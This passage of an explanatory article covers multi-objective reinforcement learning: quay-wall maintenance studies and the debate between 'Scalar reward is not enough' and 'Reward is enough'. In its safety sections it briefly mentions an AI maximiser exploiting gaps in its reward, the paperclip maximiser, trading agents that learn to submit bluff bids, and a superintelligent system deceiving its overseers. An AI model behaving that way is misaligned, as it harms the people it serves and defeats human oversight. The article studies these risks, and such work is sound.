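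Each run simulates one possible fifty-year history of decay and repair and calculates the wall's collapse risk, without simulating a collapse. Suppose half of the runs carry no risk and the other half carry 18%. The average is 9%, so the policy meets the 10% limit under SER, but under ESR half of the runs incur the penalty. Van Remmerden and colleagues chose ESR for this reason, arguing that a wall should not collapse in any run. However, ESR averages utility across runs, so it still allows a policy with a few dangerous runs if the policy saves enough money elsewhere.

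Their algorithm, MO-DCMAC, combines two earlier ones. It takes a neural network from the first, with a separate output for each part of the wall, which avoids listing all the combinations. It takes another network from the second, which Roijers had helped develop, to estimate the probability of each of 121 combinations of future cost and risk. If it estimated only the average, it would optimise for SER again. The algorithm also receives the cost and risk accrued so far, as the augmented state requires.

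The researchers compared the learned policy with four rules based on current practice. Two repair or replace everything at fixed intervals, and the other two inspect first and then treat each part according to its condition. The best rule in every test was to inspect whenever enough parts seemed to be in poor condition. The table compares that rule with the learned policy over 5,000 simulated runs each. The simple asset has eight identical parts that fail independently, and the larger wall has 26 parts.

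| Model and utility function | Score: learned / rule | Cost: learned / rule | Collapse risk: learned / rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple asset, FMECA | 13.06 / 13.27 | 1.47 / 1.62 | 5.9% / 5.6% |
| Simple asset, threshold | 2.29 / 2.45 | 1.50 / 1.62 | 5.8% / 5.4% |
| Quay wall, FMECA | 5.07 / 5.57 | 1.03 / 1.49 | 1.5% / 1.0% |
| Quay wall, threshold | 1.13 / 1.51 | 0.93 / 1.48 | 2.8% / 1.0% |
| Larger wall, FMECA | 7.29 / 10.81 | 1.44 / 1.45 | 2.2% / 4.6% |
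| Larger wall, threshold | 3.26 / 2.21 | 1.57 / 1.46 | 5.9% / 4.4% |

The learned policy has the better score in five of the six tests. Its lead on the simple asset with FMECA is small enough to be chance, given how much scores vary between runs. On the standard quay wall it cuts costs by about a third, and on the larger wall with FMECA it halves the risk at almost the same cost. It loses on the larger wall with the threshold score, where training did not settle on a stable policy. The researchers suggest that the threshold gives the program too little to learn from, since lowering the risk further does not improve the score once the risk is below 10%.

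The threshold result for the standard wall looks less reassuring given why ESR was chosen. The scores imply that the learned policy exceeds the 10% limit in roughly 2–4% of runs, compared with less than 0.5% for the inspection rule. This is consistent with the utility function, under which the savings outweighed the occasional penalty. A city that wants no dangerous runs would need a much larger penalty or a hard constraint, both of which van Remmerden and colleagues mention.

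All of this evidence comes from simulations. The wall is a simplified model, the study compares the method with simple rules but not with other learning methods, and real planners consider more than two objectives. Adding objectives takes much more computation because the number of combinations the second network must estimate grows from 121 with two objectives to 161,051 with five. The study discusses real-world use only as a future possibility, and there is no public evidence that the city has adopted the method.

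A city might first want to check how likely a maintenance policy is to violate a safety requirement. In a more recent study, *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy for three simulated bridges and computed this probability exactly instead of estimating it from sample runs. The probability was 3.5% over twenty years, although a policy with 0% was possible. The bridge model assumes that the program always knows each bridge's condition, which makes the check easier than it would be for underwater poles.

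### Difficulties that remain

An agent that has to track its accrued reward must keep receiving rewards after training, a requirement that Vamplew and Foale point out researchers had overlooked. This isn't a problem in a video game, but a robot may have trained with special cameras and sensors that are absent where it works. The quay walls present a similar problem, because the city would know how much it had spent, but the accrued collapse risk depends on the condition of wood that it rarely inspects.

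One solution is a model that predicts the missing rewards, but an agent trained with the real rewards can choose badly when it relies on predicted ones. In the earlier example, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), when the agent had actually received (4, 0) or (0, 4). The agent would then choose wrongly half the time and average 2. It would do better to take a safe route with a guaranteed (3, 3), if one were available. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend using the predicted rewards during training too, so that the agent learns to choose the safe route.

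Some users care about both single runs and averages. Mertens and colleagues, including Roijers, give the example of three employees who work with toxic substances. A large dose in one day is harmful, but so are a high monthly total and a high long-term average. In their simulation, optimising ESR led to a rotation that kept everyone near the monthly limit, though sometimes above the daily limit. Optimising SER protected the two more experienced workers at the expense of the third, as did optimising all three timescales together. The researchers conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection. The unequal protection may also be partly due to how they added up the workers' utilities, which allows gains for two people to outweigh harm to the third. They used a general-purpose search for the combined problem and call for specialised algorithms.

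The framework by Kim and colleagues covers two of these timescales. It applies one function to each run, averages the results, and then applies another function to the averages. This could suit a city that can let some of its many quay walls cost more than others but needs each one to be safe. The method also learns from existing records, without trial and error on real walls. But it assumes the function applied to each run is smooth, whereas both quay-wall scores jump at their safety limits.

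## The argument that one reward number is not enough

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) argues that a scalar reward, which is a single number rather than a vector, is a poor basis for building powerful AI systems. The paper responds to four well-known reinforcement learning researchers. Roijers was the sixth of its twelve authors, and the first was Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia, a co-author of the 2013 survey.

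### The original thesis

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember the places and perhaps mislead rivals about them, so it needs no separate goal for perception or memory. One of their main examples was AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from one signal, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the process it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

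They expected the same to happen in richer environments. Even an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects might learn about tides, invent tools and persuade people to help it. A powerful enough learner might therefore develop *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), the ability to achieve many different goals in many settings. They offered this as a conjecture and did not guarantee how quickly such an agent would learn.

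"Reward is enough" distinguishes its thesis about abilities from the older *reward hypothesis* that reward can express every goal, which came from Richard Sutton, one of the paper's four authors. An agent could become very clever by collecting pebbles even if no reward number could express what its owners wanted, so the thesis could be true even if the reward hypothesis is false. Much of the response concerns goals, and those arguments can be correct without refuting the thesis about abilities. But a reply about goals was still relevant, because "Reward is enough" treated learning with several objectives as a special case that a general method would cover.

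The response began in Australia. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a companion post that Roijers did not co-write, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain that the four researchers' influence worried them, so they assembled a team to respond. They also recall that Sutton told them in 2015, after a talk they gave, that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

### Whether intelligence needs several rewards

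Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward can produce knowledge, imitation and at least basic language, but they think other abilities depend on trade-offs. For example, an animal that turns its head to check for a predator uses time and energy to avoid a mistake, and the best balance changes as its eyesight gets worse. A speaker may also want to persuade someone without losing their trust.

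They also appeal to biology. Animals seek food, water, company and relief from pain, and these needs work on different timescales, since an animal must respond to pain immediately but can wait to eat. One brain region may put all these needs on a common scale, but their relative weights change, because food is worth more to a hungry animal.

None of this shows that one number is too few. If the description of the situation includes hunger, a single reward rule can give five points for a meal on an empty stomach and one point for a meal on a full one. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that evolution had a single objective, reproductive fitness, and produced animals with many, which is close to what Silver and colleagues had in mind. Vamplew and colleagues reply that engineers would do better to build in several objectives than to wait for an agent to develop them. This is sensible advice,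 but they concede that such practical points do not count against a theoretical hypothesis.

### Whether one number can express what people want

Silver and colleagues wrote that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", but many preferences are not weighted sums. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a reward that depends only on the current situation and action can rank all policies in the same order as a multi-objective preference only if that preference amounts to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, no such reward can represent rules such as "improve whichever objective is doing worst" or "first meet this limit, then maximise profit".

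They also found that for any policy that depends only on the current situation and involves no randomness, some single reward makes that policy optimal. A single reward would then be enough if the learner always found the best policy. In complex problems the learner usually finds a worse one, so the reward also has to rank the suboptimal policies correctly.

A defender of the single number can answer by letting the reward depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from a classic theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern about choices between uncertain outcomes. It requires four conditions:

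- *Completeness*: of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B still does so if both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Anyone who meets these conditions acts as if maximising the average of a single utility number. A designer can turn this number into a reward by giving the agent the change in utility at each step, as Kim and colleagues do for ESR, where users care about the utility of each run. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth condition, about how preferences carry over time. So a critic of scalar reward has to reject one of the conditions or accept that the reward vector is redundant in principle.

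ESR users break none of the first four, because they already average a utility number over runs. Users who judge the average outcome (SER) can break independence. Suppose a factory wants the highest profit that keeps its average emissions within a permit. Plan A earns 4 and uses up the permit exactly, while plan B earns 10 and exceeds it by 1, so the factory must choose A. Now suppose the factory runs plan C, which earns nothing and leaves 2 units unused, on half of the days. Running B on the other half gives an average profit of 5 with half a unit to spare, while running A gives an average of only 2. The factory should now switch to B, which violates independence.

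Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with such limits can fall outside their conditions. The factory isn't irrational, though, since its permit applies to the average. The conflict goes away if the whole year counts as one outcome, because the factory can then assign a utility to each possible year. One reward at the end of the year would be enough in principle, but an agent would learn very slowly from it.

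Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a *lexicographic* order, which compares options on one objective and uses the second only to break ties. No number can represent this preference, because it violates continuity. But someone who put safety first in this strict sense would refuse the smallest extra risk, whatever the benefit. Hardly anybody lives like that, since people accept the risk of driving across town to see a film.

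Completeness is easier to doubt. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable, and ask researchers to be open to other ways of describing goals. Two of the three were at Google DeepMind, so these doubts extend beyond multi-objective researchers. They are also a problem for Roijers and his co-authors, because the utility-based approach assumes that the user has a utility function, even if nobody can write it down, and any such function ranks all the options. Keeping the reward as a vector postpones the comparison until someone has to choose a policy.

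No direct reply from the four original authors has turned up. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2023), a three-page summary of the response, cites none. Doina Precup, one of the four, commented on a draft of Bowling and colleagues' paper but did not co-write it. Sutton discussed the thesis in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a recorded conversation released before the response.

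### Whether a single reward is less safe

Silver and colleagues presented the pebble collector as a positive example, but their critics likened it to the *paperclip maximiser*, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. More generally, they worry that a single measure leaves out things people care about, and that a strong maximiser will exploit those omissions. In a more ordinary example from Vamplew and colleagues, programs that trade home-generated electricity for households might learn to submit bluff bids because doing so saves their households money.

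But an engineer could subtract a penalty for bluffing from the single reward. A designer can forget an objective when listing rewards separately, just as when adding them together. And once an agent has both the list and a utility function, it maximises one number as hard as before. Having several rewards therefore doesn't make an agent safe. The more defensible claim is that separate rewards are easier to get right. Vamplew and colleagues report in their companion post that, in their work on side effects, single-objective agents sometimes needed much more tuning to find a safe policy.

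The wording on safety in *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) became stronger during revision. The preprint abstract called a single reward "undesirable" for building AGI, while the journal abstract calls it "insufficient" for AGI aligned with human interests. The journal text adds that human designers are too limited to write a single reward with guaranteed results. This is plausible, but the same designers would have to write the vector of rewards, and their limits could affect that too.

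### Preferences that are unknown, disputed or changing

The theorem proves that a utility number exists for anyone with consistent preferences. An engineer can't use it to find that number before training starts, and the case for vectors is much better on this point. The designers of a self-driving car have to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harm. They are rarely ethicists or lawyers, and other people may be responsible for what the car does. Vamplew and colleagues conclude, as the practical guide does, that those people should set the trade-off.

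Preferences may also change after training. Suppose a car has made two trips, one taking 30 minutes and 5 units of fuel, the other 20 minutes and 15 units. If each minute and each unit of fuel subtract 1 from the score, both trips score −35. When the price of fuel doubles, they should score −40 and −50. A system that stored only the totals cannot distinguish the trips and has to gather new experience, whereas one that stored time and fuel separately, as vectors, can rescore them at once. If it has already learned policies for different prices, it can also switch policies immediately.

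The two sides also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues regard several objectives as a special case of reward maximisation, while their critics regard a single reward as a vector of length one. Each approach can represent the other's problem in some form, but adding the vector's components into one number discards information that the user may need later.

That information also helps people check what an agent has done. In the companion post, a robot explains that going left took a few seconds longer but halved the chance of hitting someone. An agent that received only total scores could report little more than that going left scored best.

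The response includes a plan, taken from the 2021 practical guide, for using such explanations. In its example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should detect its own uncertainty and ask a responsible person, or shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, there is no time for either, so the system acts and people review its decision afterwards. If the trade-off was wrong, they select another policy from the set; if the predictions were wrong, they train the system further; and if an objective was missing, they add it to the model.

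Vamplew and colleagues call it "a moral imperative" for AI designers to obtain these benefits. They admit that the plan may fail with a superintelligent system, which could deceive its overseers or be too complex for them to understand, but they think trying is better. Learning with several objectives also generally takes more computation, the algorithms are less mature, and a divided committee still has to agree on a choice.

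### The 2024 paper on utility

Two years later, many of the same people wrote *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024), which argues that developers should keep rewards separate from the user's utility even when there is only one reward. Vamplew is again the first author, and Roijers is the last of twelve.

They use a mining company that can carry on as usual or gamble on exploratory digging, which might leave it unable to fulfil its contracts. Breaking a contract brings a known penalty $p$ and damage to the company's reputation $h$, which nobody can estimate well. If each kilo sells for $d$, the utility of a run is

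$$u_h = d \cdot (\text{kilos mined}) - c\,(p+h),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the company breaks its contracts and 0 otherwise. Suppose $d=1$ and $p=10$. Normal work always yields 50 kilos and fulfils the contracts, so its utility is 50. Exploration yields 120 kilos half of the time, and otherwise 10 kilos and a broken contract. Its average utility is $65 - \tfrac{1}{2}(10+h)$, or $60 - \tfrac{1}{2}h$. The managers therefore don't need an exact figure for $h$. They should explore if they think the damage is below 20, and carry on as usual if it is above.

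The program learns policies for many values of $h$, and the managers choose among them. Vamplew and colleagues propose doing the same for the user's attitude to risk and for the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much later rewards count. Developers normally fix both before training, and users never see what difference these settings make.

The paper acknowledges in a footnote that standard reinforcement learning also maximises a measure of utility. Its objection is that the developer chooses that measure when the end user could. This position is more careful than the one from 2022, and the theorem about utility numbers does not undermine it.

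The paper also discusses *satisficing* agents, which aim for enough instead of as much as possible. If an agent needs 10 units of a resource, its utility could be minus the distance from 10, so that collecting 10 units scores 0 and collecting 15 scores −5. This discourages overcollection by changing the shape of the utility function while keeping a single reward, which weakens the link between safety and the number of rewards. The paper is a short proposal without experiments, so it does not show how well any of this works in practice.

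### Alignment in the wider field, and Roijers's own statements

The multi-objective community now counts *alignment*, making AI systems act in line with what people want, among its subjects. The 2026 call for the MODeM workshop, which Rădulescu circulated, opens by saying that modelling several objectives can be essential for "human-AI alignment", and lists alignment, ethical AI and explainable AI among its topics. Roijers is now only an adviser to the workshop, so the call is better evidence of the community's interests than of his. Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues go further, without Roijers, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, which applies vector rewards to *pluralistic* alignment, where an AI system has to take account of people with conflicting values.

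Research on chatbots has taken up similar ideas. Developers usually train chatbots on human feedback by condensing people's judgements into a single reward. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a move in alignment research towards separate rewards for separate objectives. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses one such method and classes it as a research formulation that companies do not yet generally use to build their products.

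Roijers's personal views on AI risk are harder to establish. He co-wrote the 2022 response and the 2024 paper with Vamplew as first author, and neither text identifies who wrote which passage. Their warnings about AGI have a precedent in a 2018 paper on human-aligned AI that Vamplew, Dazeley, Foale and two others wrote without Roijers. A brief search found no interviews, talks or signed statements by Roijers alone on AI risk or regulation.
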